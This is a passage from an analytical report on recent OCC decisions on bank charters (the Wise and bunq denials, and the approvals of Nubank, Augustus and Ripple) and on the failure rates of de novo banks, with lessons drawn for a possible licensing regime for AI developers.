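In Wise's case they plainly would. Wise National Trust had never served a customer, so it had no compliance record, and the OCC looked mainly at its sponsor's. The new bank would have used Wise US's program and relied on the group's staff. It was also meant to help the group grow, which would have sent more payments through a program regulators already considered deficient. If Wise had proposed a bank with its own program and an experienced compliance team, the order would have been weaker evidence of how that bank would behave.

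Two former OCC employees disagreed about how much the order mattered. Carl Goss, a former lawyer there, told Banking Dive that a denial seemed "pretty much a foregone conclusion" once the states had acted. Prescott Ford, a former examiner, told Seay that the OCC would not have taken more than a year to refuse if the order alone had decided the matter.

The OCC's decision came 400 days after Wise applied. That delay fits Ford's view, but it could also mean that the OCC was giving Wise time to fix its problems. The letter supports a reading between these two, since the OCC did not treat the order as decisive but made clear that it could not approve the bank until Wise had corrected the deficiencies the states had found. The lack of fiduciary experience would have been a problem even without the order, though the OCC did not say whether it would have refused the charter for that alone.

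Outsiders cannot fully check the OCC's reasoning, because the agency relied partly on its field investigation and on information from other regulators, and it published neither. It also did not explain which parts of the new bank's anti-money-laundering program were inadequate or what a stronger program would contain. A later applicant can learn from the letter what kinds of experience its managers need, but not how good its program has to be.

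### What Wise did next

In its July 24 announcement, Wise called the problems in the letter "historical issues" that it had been addressing. It said it had improved its investigations, reporting and customer data since the consent order, and put more resources into its American compliance program. The OCC had apparently not seen enough improvement to change its mind, since it described the noncompliance in its letter as continuing.

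Wise also said that the original plan no longer made sense. The plan had depended on a master account at the Federal Reserve, which in May 2026 proposed changes to its policy on payment system access and generally paused access for uninsured trust banks. Even if approved, Wise National Trust might therefore not have served its intended purpose.

Wise told the OCC that it would apply again for a national trust bank charter, this time under the GENIUS Act, a federal law on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar). *The OCC's "Wise" Decision*, a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, reported that Wise had abandoned the trust charter and would instead seek permission to issue stablecoins. Wise's own announcement contradicts the claim that it had abandoned the charter.

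In October, Wise still intended to reapply, according to CNA's *Money transfer firm Wise raises revenue growth outlook as cross-border volumes jump*. In mid-November, Stockopedia's *Wise share price up 5% with outlook at top end* reported that the company still relied on intermediaries in the United States. As far as is publicly known, Wise had not filed a new application or appealed to the OCC's ombudsman by then.

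Wise's London shares fell by as much as 11 percent during the day the refusal was announced, and its American shares fell by about 6 percent, Seay reported. But Wise could still transmit money under its licenses from 48 states. In the half-year it reported in November, its customers worldwide moved $141 billion across borders, 24 percent more than a year earlier. An AI licensing law would have to settle whether a refused developer could also continue its existing work while it prepared another application.

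### The bank bunq proposed

bunq has operated as a bank in the Netherlands since 2015. It first applied for an American charter in April 2023 and withdrew after 301 days, citing a "difference of views" between American and Dutch regulators, according to Banking Dive. It tried again in January 2026. PYMNTS's *European Neobank bunq Files for Banking License in US* described its intended customers as "digital nomads," people who live and work between Europe and the United States. bunq planned to start in cities with many expatriates and to use European financial records to help newcomers obtain credit.

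The new bank, bunq US Bank, would have taken deposits and issued unsecured credit cards, according to the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026). Customers would have chosen among four subscription plans, the most basic free. The bank expected to earn most of its revenue from the monthly fees and interchange, the payment a card issuer receives when a customer pays with the card.

bunq's Dutch bank also offers credit cards, but they are secured, which means that the customer puts up money to cover the debt. If the holder of an unsecured card stops paying, the bank may have nothing to collect. So the new bank's main loan product was one that bunq did not offer at home, and one that exposed the lender to much larger losses.

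### Where the capital would come from

bunq US Bank proposed to start with $50 million. The application said that this would come from the personal holdings of Ali Niknam, bunq's founder and majority owner. Later information indicated that the Dutch bank would pay Niknam a dividend and that he would put that money into the American one. The OCC asked about this several times, in writing and in interviews, but never received a clear account of where the money would come from or proof that it was available.

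The source of the money mattered because a dividend would depend on what the Dutch bank could afford to pay. That bank's profits had fallen in 2024 and 2025, and a dividend would have taken money out of one bank to support another.

During the review, the organizers submitted new financial projections that raised the starting capital to $58.3 million. They didn't explain what had changed in their assumptions or where the extra $8.3 million would come from. The increase, which would normally help an application, raised another question because the organizers had offered no analysis showing that either amount suited the bank's risks. The OCC concluded that the proposed capital would not have been enough for the bank's planned business in a competitive market.

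### Loan losses and figures from comparable banks

A card lender has to estimate how many customers will fall behind on their payments and how much it will lose. It then records an allowance for credit losses, which is the amount it does not expect to collect. Adding to the allowance counts as an expense, so a lender that underestimates its losses will appear more profitable and better capitalized than it is.

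bunq took its expected delinquency rate, the share of card debt on which payments would be late, from its Dutch bank's projections for the European market. The OCC found this inadequate support for an unsecured card business in the United States. It compared the proposed allowance with those of other credit card banks that it supervises and found bunq's lower. The organizers then raised the allowance but supplied no analysis, and the OCC still did not find their assumptions credible "based on peer analysis."

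The OCC published none of the figures, but a hypothetical example shows how much such a comparison can matter. Suppose a credit card bank starts with $60 million of capital and expects to lose $18 million over three years, before counting bad loans. After three years, it will have $250 million in card loans and $400 million in total assets. Its organizers set aside 4 percent of the card loans for losses, while comparable banks set aside 10 percent.

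| | Organizers' allowance | Comparable banks' allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $60 million | $60 million |
| Losses before bad loans | $18 million | $18 million |
| Allowance for credit losses | $10 million | $25 million |
| Capital at the end | $32 million | $17 million |
| Leverage ratio at the end | 8% | 4.25% |

On the organizers' assumption, the bank just meets the OCC's usual 8 percent minimum for a new bank. On the other assumption, it falls far short and would need to start with about $75 million. An official who had only the application could check the organizers' arithmetic and find nothing wrong. To see the problem, the official would need to know how much other card lenders lose.

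The OCC has that knowledge because it supervises such lenders, so it can question a forecast without making a complete one of its own. But such a comparison depends on which banks the officials choose, and the OCC did not identify them or say how far bunq's allowance was below theirs. Expatriates recently arrived from Europe might also repay their cards at a different rate from most Americans. It was up to bunq to show this, and the OCC found no analysis that did.

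The OCC made two more criticisms that relied on knowledge of the market, though it did not say that it had used other banks' figures. It considered bunq's business and marketing plans unrealistic given the competition for credit card customers, and it thought bunq had not budgeted for the cost of attracting customers in the US, where few people knew of it.

### bunq's managers and its history

The OCC said that none of the proposed managers, organizers or directors had experience with unsecured credit cards. Some had worked at banks, but in specialized areas such as wealth management and information technology. Niknam ran a bank that was not subject to American law. The application also did not explain how the group would gain the missing knowledge before the bank opened.

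The proposed chief executive knew little about national banking law and planned to work part-time. He would have spent most of the year outside the United States and much of his time on other companies, including related ones whose boards he would stay on. The bank needed more of its chief executive's attention because it was new and its managers had never run its main product.

The formal sponsor of bunq's application was a proposed American holding company that was not yet operating, so the OCC did not carry out the assessment it makes of an existing sponsor. It still considered the Dutch bank's history, because the Dutch bank and the proposed US bank had similar business plans and Niknam would ultimately control both.

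The Dutch bank's history was unfavorable, with no full year of profit until fiscal 2023, eight years after it began operating. The OCC attributed that profit largely to changes in the European Central Bank's interest rates, since the bank earned much of its income from its reserve balances, and noted that profits fell when rates did. It saw this as a sign that subscription fees were a limited source of income and that the business was exposed to rate changes. The organizers had not shown how they would manage those risks in the United States.

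### The finding on character

Because bunq US Bank would have had insured deposits, the OCC also considered several factors from federal deposit insurance law. One was the general character and fitness of the bank's management, which the OCC judged unfavorably because of "transparency concerns regarding inconsistencies" in what the managers had told the agency.

The OCC did not accuse anyone of lying or list the inconsistent statements. The clearest example in the letter is the changing explanations of the capital, which might have resulted from poor preparation or a real change of plan. Either way, supervisors depend on a bank's managers for much of what they know about it, and managers who cannot give a consistent account of its starting capital are risky to rely on.

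The OCC learned how the managers dealt with a regulator by asking them questions and comparing the answers. This finding did not depend on a forecast or another company's record. An official reviewing an AI developer could use the same method.

### What bunq did next

bunq told Reuters that the OCC wanted a plan built more specifically for the American market, more experience with the products and more detail about its finances, according to CNA's *US regulator rejects Dutch fintech Bunq's application for national bank charter*. That is a fair summary of much of the letter, but it leaves out the finding on character. The company said it would address the OCC's concerns and continue to pursue a banking business in the United States.

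Niknam recalled on LinkedIn that getting a Dutch banking license in 2014 had also seemed impossible, Banking Dive reported. A few days later, bunq told Seay that it was working through the OCC's feedback. In these August statements, the company did not mention an appeal or give a date for a new application, and no later filing is publicly known.

### How the two refusals differ

The OCC refused Wise's application mainly because of how an existing company had behaved, and bunq's because its organizers could not support their plan for a new company. The OCC's formal findings in the two cases overlap only in those about the organizers and managers.

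| Subject | Wise | bunq | Did the OCC use other banks' figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | Deficient | No separate finding | No |
| Organizers' knowledge of banking law | Deficient | Deficient | No |
| Managers' and directors' competence | Deficient | Deficient | No |
| Capital | No finding | Deficient | Yes, for loan losses |
| Prospects for profit | No finding | Deficient | Yes, for loan losses |
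| Safe and sound operation | No separate finding | Deficient | Indirectly, through the same loss estimates |
| Character of management | Not considered | Deficient | No |

The OCC could identify even some of bunq's financial failings without comparing it with other banks. The organizers had given different sources for the $50 million and had not explained the additional $8.3 million. The OCC did need other banks' figures to show that the loss estimates were too low, which made the capital and profit forecasts built on them unreliable.

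A new agency for licensing AI developers would struggle to make that second kind of judgment until it had collected figures from companies already in the field. It could more easily refuse a developer for reasons like those in the Wise letter, but it would still need evidence. State examiners had already inspected Wise US under established rules and recorded their findings. A developer that had never been subject to comparable rules or inspections would have no such record, however carelessly it had behaved.

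The two companies also have different work to do before they reapply. bunq could write a new plan, document its funding and hire people who have run an American credit card business. Wise can hire new managers too, as Goss told Banking Dive he would do in its place. But it must also show that a program serving millions of existing customers now works, and its quarterly reports to the states are due to continue until the middle of 2027.

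## Approvals with conditions and an application returned, 2025–2026

In the eight months before it refused Wise and bunq, the OCC gave preliminary approval to the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, the payments company Augustus, and the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Each approval came with conditions that the OCC can enforce like its other orders. The three approval letters show what the OCC requires of applicants it is willing to charter, but they contain much less about why it approved these three.

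### The three banks

Nubank, which claims more than 127 million customers worldwide, applied for a national bank charter on September 30, 2025, according to its *Nu secures approval to establish US national bank*. It plans an online bank that would offer American consumers insured deposits and loans and hold digital assets such as cryptocurrency for them. The OCC conditionally approved the application 121 days later, in *Conditional Approval #1362* (2026), dated January 29, 2026.

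Augustus started in 2022 and already processes payments in Europe. The company describes its mission as "upgrading clearing to the AI era" in Markets Media's *OCC approves Augustus as first clearing bank for AI era*. (Clearing means passing payments between banks and settling what they owe each other.) The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1374* (2026) describes a full-service bank that would take deposits, lend, handle payments for foreign banks and later issue a stablecoin through a subsidiary. It does not mention artificial intelligence. The FDIC, which approved the bank's deposit insurance in August 2026, says AI companies would be among the bank's customers.

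Ripple's national trust bank will have a narrower business. It will manage the reserves behind RLUSD, a stablecoin that a Ripple subsidiary issues under a New York trust charter, and hold cryptocurrency for institutions. It will not issue the stablecoin, take deposits or lend. Ripple applied in July 2025, and the OCC granted preliminary approval on December 12 in *Application to Charter Ripple National Trust Bank* (2025). Ripple announced final approval on October 26, 2026, but had not given an opening date, Crypto Valley Journal reported.

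| | Nubank | Augustus | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bank | Full-service, insured deposits | Full-service, insured deposits | Trust bank, no deposits |
| Applied | September 30, 2025 | December 18, 2025 | July 2025 |
| Preliminary approval | January 29, 2026 (121 days) | May 8, 2026 (141 days) | December 12, 2025 (about 5 months) |
| Final approval | None known by mid-November 2026 | None known by mid-November 2026 | Announced October 26, 2026 (10½ months later) |
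| Capital at opening | At least $504 million | At least $52.5 million | No separate figure |
| Capital for the first three years | 11% leverage ratio | 10% leverage ratio | At least $11.7 million, half of it in liquid assets, plus 180 days of expenses in liquid assets |
| Activities | Must comply with the new stablecoin law | Must comply with the new stablecoin law | Trust business only; must comply with the new stablecoin law |
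| New directors and senior executives | Need the OCC's non-objection for three years | Need the OCC's non-objection for three years | Need the OCC's non-objection for three years |
| Significant changes of plan | 60 days' notice and the OCC's non-objection | 60 days' notice and the OCC's non-objection | 60 days' notice and the OCC's non-objection |

The OCC's 120-day target runs from the date an application is complete. None of the letters includes that date, so the table cannot show whether the agency met the target. The approvals were quick by recent standards. Matthew Bisanz, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said in *Applicants Race To Secure National Bank Charters* (Stewart, 2026) that preliminary approval generally takes six to eight months and final approval another year.

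### Capital and liquid assets

The OCC's usual minimum leverage ratio for a new bank is 8 percent, but it required 11 percent from Nubank and 10 percent from Augustus. Before any losses, Nubank's $504 million of capital would support about $4.6 billion of assets at its required ratio, and Augustus's $52.5 million would support $525 million. The difference in opening capital therefore probably reflects the size of the banks' plans more than a difference in how risky the OCC thought they were. The OCC did not explain either ratio in its letters.

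The OCC required Ripple's bank to hold at least $11.7 million in tier 1 capital and to keep liquid assets, minus what it owes, equal to at least half of its capital. Liquid assets are cash, short-term deposits at insured banks, and government debt due within 90 days. The OCC set a dollar minimum rather than a leverage ratio, which would reveal little about a bank that will mostly look after other people's assets.

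Ripple's bank must also hold enough liquid assets to pay 180 days of expenses, and it may not count the same assets toward both requirements. Only the expenses it would have while closing down count, so it can leave out items such as research and development. The OCC evidently wanted the bank to be able to pay for its own closure.

This second requirement could be the more demanding one. If closing down would cost the bank $20 million a year, it would need about $9.9 million to cover 180 days, plus $5.85 million, which is half of its minimum capital. The total, about $15.7 million, is more than the $11.7 million minimum, and most of it would have to come from the owners because borrowed money does not count.

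A regulator could apply this idea to AI licenses more easily than the leverage ratio. A developer that ran out of money would still have dangerous models to guard, and the regulator could require it to set aside the money for this in advance.

### Activities and changes of plan

The OCC limits Ripple's bank to the trust business described in its application. The bank also must not become a "bank" under the Bank Holding Company Act, a status that would subject Ripple to the limits on bank holding companies. Nubank and Augustus may engage in most banking activities, as long as those activities are in their plans.

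All three must also adapt to the GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law, and to any other applicable law that takes effect later. Nubank and Ripple may have to stop or sell an activity. The OCC alone decides whether they have complied. This condition let the OCC approve the banks while regulators were still writing rules under the GENIUS Act. An AI licensing agency would face unfinished rules more often and could use a similar condition, but investors might be reluctant to finance a developer whose permitted business could shrink at any time.

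Each bank must give the OCC 60 days' notice of a significant departure from its business plan. The letters explicitly include changes to the plan's risk and operating limits. For example, a bank that had planned to lend no more than $5 million to any one borrower would have to ask before raising that limit, even if it offered no new product.

Nubank could also lose its approval over a material change, including any that would move the date when it expects to become profitable.

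### Managers and outside checks

For each bank, the OCC extended the usual list of senior executives whose appointment it can block. At Augustus, it added the chief information security officer. At Nubank and Ripple, it also added the heads of technology and compliance, the anti-money-laundering officer, and the executives who run the fiduciary business. Nubank's list also includes the executive who oversees digital asset custody.

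The OCC approved Nubank before it had received all the background check results, but reserved the right to reject an individual or withdraw the whole approval if it learned something unfavorable. The two-step process makes that risk tolerable because the bank cannot yet do business after the first approval. It would be a poor way to license an AI developer whose staff could start training a model once they had the first approval.

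Foreign control did not prevent approval. The OCC waived the citizenship requirement for two of Nubank's five directors and one of Augustus's three, and it waived residency requirements for directors of all three banks.

Augustus must also hire an independent reviewer to test its electronic banking platform before it opens. The reviewer must check every point of access, including for vulnerability to break-ins and viruses, and confirm in writing that the security measures work. Unlike most of what the OCC examines at the application stage, this review tests something the organizers have built. All three banks must also submit a full description of their final computer systems, and they cannot open until the OCC is satisfied with it.

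### Zerohash's returned application

Zerohash, which provides digital asset services to other financial firms, applied for a national trust bank charter in early March 2026. The OCC returned the application on July 17 without a decision, according to *Zerohash charter application returned in first for OCC* (Lucy, 2026), published four weeks later. The company planned to reapply by the end of August, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

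The OCC had announced a month earlier, on June 17, that it would send back incomplete applications. Two advisers who spoke to Stewart suspected that some applicants were using AI to write theirs. One of them, Michele Alt of the consulting firm Klaros Group, had submitted Nubank's application. She said that AI could produce an application in minutes but not "the critical analysis that underpins it." Neither adviser said that Zerohash had used AI this way.

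The OCC has published no letter explaining what Zerohash's application lacked. It returned the application after more than four months, rather than within days as it might with an incomplete form. It may have asked for information and been dissatisfied with the answers, which is one of the grounds for a return. It may also have had doubts about the business that would have led to a denial if the review had continued. The return was much milder for Zerohash than a denial would have been, because it left no official finding against the company's managers or plan on record.

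According to the headline of Lucy's article, the return was a first for the OCC. The agency does not routinely announce returns, so outsiders can know only that this was the first to become public.

### How many applications succeed

The OCC does not publish a running count of what happens to charter applications. The most recent figures come from several speeches and announcements.

| Outcome | Latest public figure |
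|---|---|
| Applications received | 40 in the 18 months to August 2026 |
| Approved | 28 in the two years to November 2026 |
| Denied | 2 published (Wise and bunq) |
| Returned | 1 known (Zerohash) |
| Withdrawn | No figure |
| Pending | "Several dozen" in November 2026 |

Of the 40 applications the OCC reported, 23 involved digital assets, according to Comptroller Gould's remarks in Treasury Today (2026). He gave the figures for approved and pending applications in a November 18 speech, which Newsroom America summarized in *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026).

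These numbers are hard to reconcile. If all 28 approvals came from the 40 applications, only nine applications would remain after the two denials and the return, not several dozen. Many companies may have applied since August, and Gould may also have counted conversions, in which an existing state bank becomes a national one. PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026) reports, for example, that the OCC approved two new trust banks and one conversion on September 18. Pizzolato's count of more than two dozen approvals in 2026 by July also fits poorly with Gould's 28 over two years.

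Nobody outside the OCC can therefore work out how likely an application is to succeed. Twenty-eight approvals and two denials would be a success rate of 93 percent. The rate would fall to 70 percent if it also counted Zerohash's returned application and a hypothetical nine applicants who withdrew after officials told them privately that they would fail. The unpublished number of withdrawals matters more than any published figure, because weak applications have long usually ended in withdrawal.

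The OCC's promise to publish denials may change that. Mondaq's *OCC Clarifies Licensing Decisions Process* presents public denials as an alternative to privately suggesting that applicants withdraw, and warns that they could harm the rejected companies. That possible harm also gives an applicant that fears denial a stronger reason to withdraw before the OCC decides, and the public would then learn no more than before.

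### Reasons for refusal and reasons for approval

The OCC must explain its decision on an application only when it refuses. *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No*, an article by the fraud-prevention software company SEON, argues that the agency explains its legal authority at length in the approvals but hardly explains its judgment of the applicant.

In the three letters, the OCC explains in detail why a bank may hold cryptocurrency to pay network fees, and cites its earlier rulings. On the merits of each applicant, it states that the proposal "meets certain regulatory and policy requirements," but does not list those requirements. It then names the proposed managers and says it does not object to them.

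The OCC's approvals are difficult to compare with its refusals. It found even bunq's revised capital of $58.3 million insufficient but accepted $52.5 million from Augustus, another online bank with insured deposits. The difference may be justified, since bunq planned to offer unsecured credit cards and could not document its funding. But the OCC did not publish Augustus's projected loan losses or say how it judged them, so a reader cannot tell whether it held the two banks to the same standard.

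The OCC also criticized bunq's proposed chief executive for knowing little about American banking law. But Augustus's chief executive, Ferdinand Dabitz, was 25 years old and came from the payments company. Augustus had hired Greg Quarles, a former OCC official who had run Green Dot Bank, as president, according to National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026). OCC policy allows experienced executives to make up for organizers who lack experience. Quarles probably did so for Dabitz, but this is not stated in the letter.

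The treatment of past misconduct is the hardest to compare. An order against Wise's American company counted heavily against Wise's application. When a commenter raised past enforcement actions against Ripple's affiliates, the OCC replied that any connection with the new bank's activities was "attenuated," that supervisors could best evaluate it later, and that many of the actions were no longer being actively pursued. The two cases may well differ as much as the OCC implied, because Wise's bank would have relied on the same program that state examiners had found deficient. But the OCC did not name the actions against Ripple's affiliates or explain why they were remote from the bank's work.

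The OCC addressed the subject only because a member of the public raised it. It answered the main points of nine comment letters on Ripple over several pages and the single letter on Nubank in a paragraph. SEON identified only one explicit favorable finding on a chartering criterion in the OCC's 2026 approvals. The finding concerned the profitability of Connectia, a trust bank with a Japanese parent, and the OCC made it after four commenters had objected to the application.

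Commenters can see only the public parts of an application, and several who wrote about Ripple complained about this. The OCC answered that they had still submitted "voluminous comments." The OCC received two comment letters on Augustus, both objecting that the bank's plan for serving its community was not open to inspection, and found that this raised no significant concern.

The conditions show some of what worried the OCC. It required 180 days of closing costs from Ripple's bank, presumably because it was concerned about how a failed crypto company would wind up. But the conditions don't show how large the OCC thought each risk was or why it believed each condition would be enough.

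A refused applicant has an interest in knowing why. When an agency approves the wrong company, the decision mostly harms outsiders, who have at least as much interest in seeing what the agency relied on. A licensing law for AI could require the agency to publish its reasons for both approvals and refusals, leaving out security details.

### Whether approvals have been too easy

Banks and their trade groups have complained about the approvals since crypto companies began applying. In 2025 the American Bankers Association and others asked the OCC to postpone them, questioning whether the companies planned to do the fiduciary work that trust banks do, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). In October 2026 the Independent Community Bankers of America sued the agency, accusing it of admitting crypto firms without the scrutiny that community banks face, according to PYMNTS's *Ripple Gets OCC’s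 OK to Launch National Trust Bank* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has said that the approvals violate the National Bank Act and put the financial system at risk. The Block's *Ripple gains final OCC approval to launch national trust bank* (2026) reported that the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, replied that the charters are limited to trust activities and that the companies chose to submit to federal supervision.

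When the OCC announced its approval of Ripple and four other trust applicants in December 2025, it said it had given them "the same rigorous review" as other applicants (OCC 2025). In remarks published in May, Gould said, "We don't have a zero-risk tolerance anymore," and that the law requires a reasonable chance of success (ABA Banking Journal 2026). In August he said that his job was not "incumbent protection," according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC's Gould defends charter approvals for crypto activity* (2026).

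Gould has a point about the critics' motives, since existing banks would lose business to the new ones, but that does not make the critics wrong. The OCC refused Wise and bunq, so it does not approve everyone, and it required more capital from Nubank and Augustus than its usual minimum. It has mostly not published the evidence and reasoning that would show whether it examined the crypto trust companies as closely as it would a community bank.

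The charge of political favoritism centers on World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that President Trump co-founded. It applied for a trust charter in January 2026. Lawmakers raised the conflict of interest, but Gould, whom Trump had appointed, said the OCC would not delay its review, National Mortgage News reported. World Liberty has since received conditional approval, according to The Block. This does not prove favoritism, because an ordinary applicant could also expect the OCC to proceed on time. But when the OCC approves a charter without publishing its reasons, it has little evidence to rebut the suspicion. The same problem would arise with an AI license if the president had a stake in the developer.

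Applicants expect the OCC's attitude to depend on who is president. Alt told Stewart there was a "race to the courthouse" to get applications filed and processed before Trump's term ends in January 2029. She and Bisanz recalled that some companies with conditional approval never received final approval after President Biden took office. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the rush had produced a backlog that the OCC's limited staff might not clear in time.

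## New banks chartered from 2000 to 2008 and the fall in applications afterwards

The banks the OCC approved in 2025 and 2026 are too new to show whether it chose well. Banks that opened from 2000 to 2008 are a better test, because they went through the worst financial crisis in decades while still young. The history of new banks offers some evidence on whether entry licensing keeps weak companies out of a market, as its supporters expect, and whether it keeps out competition, as its critics expect.

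### How many new banks failed

In *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (2016), Lee and Yom of the FDIC followed 1,042 of the 1,341 institutions that state and federal authorities chartered from 2000 to 2008. The 1,042 were community banks, which are mostly small banks that take deposits and lend locally. Lee and Yom mainly wanted to study banks that started with no customers, so they excluded, for example, new banks that belonged to a group with other banks.

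By September 2014, the new banks had failed at more than twice the rate of small established ones.

| Outcome by September 2014 | New banks | Small established banks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 12.8% (133 banks) | 4.9% |
| Merged or closed without failing | 19.7% (205 banks) | 25.3% |
| Still operating | 67.5% (704 banks) | 69.8% |

If the new banks had failed at the same rate as the established banks, about 51 would have failed instead of 133. The comparison is a little unfair to the new banks, because the established banks were more than 15 years old and had already survived the years when a bank is weakest.

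The 12.8 percent failure rate among approved banks does not show whether screening worked, because nobody knows what would have happened to the applicants who never got a charter. Suppose officials turned away 200 other groups. If 80 of those banks would have failed, the officials were good at spotting weak applicants, although they also kept out 120 sound banks. If 26 would have failed, about the same rate as among the approved banks, the officials did no better than choosing at random.

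The results show that many weak banks opened even though a new bank needed both a charter and the FDIC's approval for deposit insurance. About three-quarters of the banks had state charters and the FDIC as their federal supervisor, so the results reflect the judgment of state officials and the FDIC more than the OCC's.

The new banks' failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $8.9 billion, or about $67 million each. These banks accounted for 27 percent of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3 percent of the cost. IndyMac, a large lender that was not one of the new banks, cost more than $12 billion. Even if regulators had screened out every new community bank that later failed, most of the losses would still have occurred. An AI agency that concentrated on new companies could similarly overlook the ones able to do the most damage.

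### Why the failures came late

New banks lose money at first, but they seldom fail during that period. The typical bank in the study started with capital worth roughly half to three-quarters of its assets, so it could absorb large losses. Its assets then more than doubled in the first year. As it grew, its capital fell to about the same share of assets as at established banks, but its earnings stayed below theirs for years. Its loans also looked healthier than they were, because borrowers rarely stop paying soon after they borrow.

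The banks that failed did so at an average age of about seven years. Their capital, earnings and loans began to deteriorate roughly three years before they failed. Five years before failure, when they were typically about two years old, they had been more profitable than the banks that went on to survive or merge, so an examiner looking only at profits then would have picked the wrong banks as the strongest.

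Much of the early profit probably came from lending to builders and property developers. Lee and Yom found that construction and development loans averaged 19.5 percent of assets at the failed banks and 9.5 percent at the survivors. A bank often lends a developer extra money at the start to cover the interest until the project is finished, so the developer appears to be paying on time even if the project is in trouble.

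Lee and Yom also found that banks with less capital, lower earnings and more overdue loans were more likely to fail. Of the types of lending they tested, they singled out construction and development as a significant risk, even after controlling for those differences.

Failure rates also differed widely by location, with 38 percent of the new banks failing in Georgia and 7 percent in California. Local property markets, weaker screening in Georgia, or both could explain the difference, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

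### Departures from the business plan

The OCC requires new banks to seek its approval before they deviate significantly from their plans, so it would help to know how many failures began with such a deviation. Lee and Yom did not measure this, and their figures combine banks that switched to construction lending with banks that had proposed it from the beginning.

In a letter to banks, the FDIC (2009) listed "significant deviations from approved business plans" among the common features of new banks that had failed or were in trouble, along with rapid growth, unstable funding and poor oversight of outside companies. It wrote that some banks had changed their plans in the first few years without adequate controls for the added risk.

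This evidence is weaker than it looks because the FDIC gave no figures and did not compare the troubled banks with healthy ones, which may have changed their plans just as often. A bank could also get into trouble by following its plan. If officials approved a plan for heavy construction lending in 2005, enforcing it would not have saved the bank in 2009. The requirement is still useful because it gives supervisors a chance to object before a bank takes on a new risk, but how well it works depends on their judgment at the time.

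### The longer period of special supervision

The same 2009 letter extended the FDIC's special supervision of new banks from three years to seven. Most of the recent failures among banks insured for less than seven years had come in the fourth through seventh years, after the old period ended. More than a quarter of the 81 banks that had failed so far in 2009 were chartered after 2000, according to American Banker's *New-Bank Probation Extended, Intensified*. Until it was seven years old, a bank now had to have a full examination every year, hold extra capital and get the FDIC's approval for material changes to its plan.

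Years before the crisis, the FDIC already had reason to think three years of stricter requirements was too short, but it did not extend them until banks were failing. *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis* (Yom, 2005) reported that the agency's monitoring system counted banks as young until they were eight years old, because research had shown that they took more than three years to mature.

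The FDIC returned the period of closer supervision for new banks to three years in April 2016. Eberley and Pearce (2016) recommended the change in a staff memo, *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing and De Novo Institution*, citing stronger rules for all banks and better supervision of new ones. The number of banks on the FDIC's problem list had also fallen from 884 at the end of 2010 to 203 in September 2015. These are reasonable grounds for relaxing a rule, but officials also saw a healthy industry in 2005, and the banks that open in good times are the most likely to need longer supervision.

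The seven-year period applied only to state banks that the FDIC supervised, never to national banks. The OCC's usual restrictions on new banks still last three years. Given the timing Lee and Yom found, the typical failing bank would have shown its first clear signs of trouble about a year after those restrictions ended. The OCC would still have been examining the bank, but the bank would no longer have needed permission to change its plan.

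### The collapse in new banks

After the crisis, people almost stopped forming banks. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) counted an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006 and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Earlier recessions had also reduced the number of new banks, but it had always recovered when the economy did.

These figures cover only banks that opened, not groups that applied unsuccessfully or gave up before applying, so they cannot by themselves show whether officials had become stricter.

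The OCC's 28 approvals in the two years to November 2026 suggest that interest has revived, but they are not a count of new banks for 2025 and 2026, because they may include conversions, they leave out state charters, and some of the approved banks may open much later or never. Many of the recent applicants also want to hold cryptocurrency or process payments. But Jones and colleagues studied traditional banks and did not claim to know how many companies with unusual plans would seek charters.

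Founders needed a charter throughout the period, yet the number of new banks ranged from nearly 300 in some years to almost none in others. Many new companies can therefore enter an industry that requires a license. Whether the requirement protects existing companies depends on what officials demand and how attractive the business is.

### Interest rates, demand and regulation

Many bankers and politicians blamed the collapse in new banks on the rules adopted after the crisis. Adams and Gramlich, at the Federal Reserve, tested this explanation in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014). They used records from every American county from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates and on local conditions such as population and incomes. They also ran a version starting in 1999, which let them include local unemployment and people's credit histories.

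A bank earns much of its income from the difference between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors, and that difference tends to shrink when rates are very low. New banks are more exposed to this than established banks because they have no older loans at higher rates and keep more of their money in short-term assets. Adams and Gramlich found that new banks' interest margins followed the Federal Reserve's main short-term rate much more closely than those of established banks.

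They could not measure regulation directly. Instead, their model included a single change in 2010, the year of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the crisis. They then asked how many new banks the model would predict with and without that change. These are the results of the version that began in 1999:

| Conditions in the model | New banks predicted in a year |
|---|---|
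| Economy of 2006, without the 2010 change | 136 |
| Economy of 2013, without the 2010 change | 34 |
| Economy of 2006, with the 2010 change | 9 |

The weaker economy and lower interest rates alone reduced the prediction from 136 to 34, a fall of 75 percent. This is the basis for the conclusion that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened without new regulation.

In the last row, which assumes the healthy economy of 2006, the 2010 change alone reduced the prediction by 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many potential founders had more than one reason not to start a bank, and removing one would not have changed their decision. The study therefore does not show that regulation caused at most a quarter of the decline.

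It also doesn't show that regulation caused 94 percent of the decline. The 2010 change captures everything that was different after the crisis, including investors' fear of banks and any special effect of near-zero interest rates. Rates in the data had never fallen below 1.1 percent before the crisis, so there was little data for estimating that effect. Adams and Gramlich accept that regulation alone might have caused nearly all of the decline or none of it.

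They had other evidence that regulation was not the whole explanation. Established banks were also opening fewer branches in new areas, and special rules for new banks could hardly have caused that. Another reason the FDIC's seven-year period is unlikely to be the main cause is that founders who disliked it could have applied for a national charter instead, yet very few new banks of any kind opened.

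### After interest rates rose

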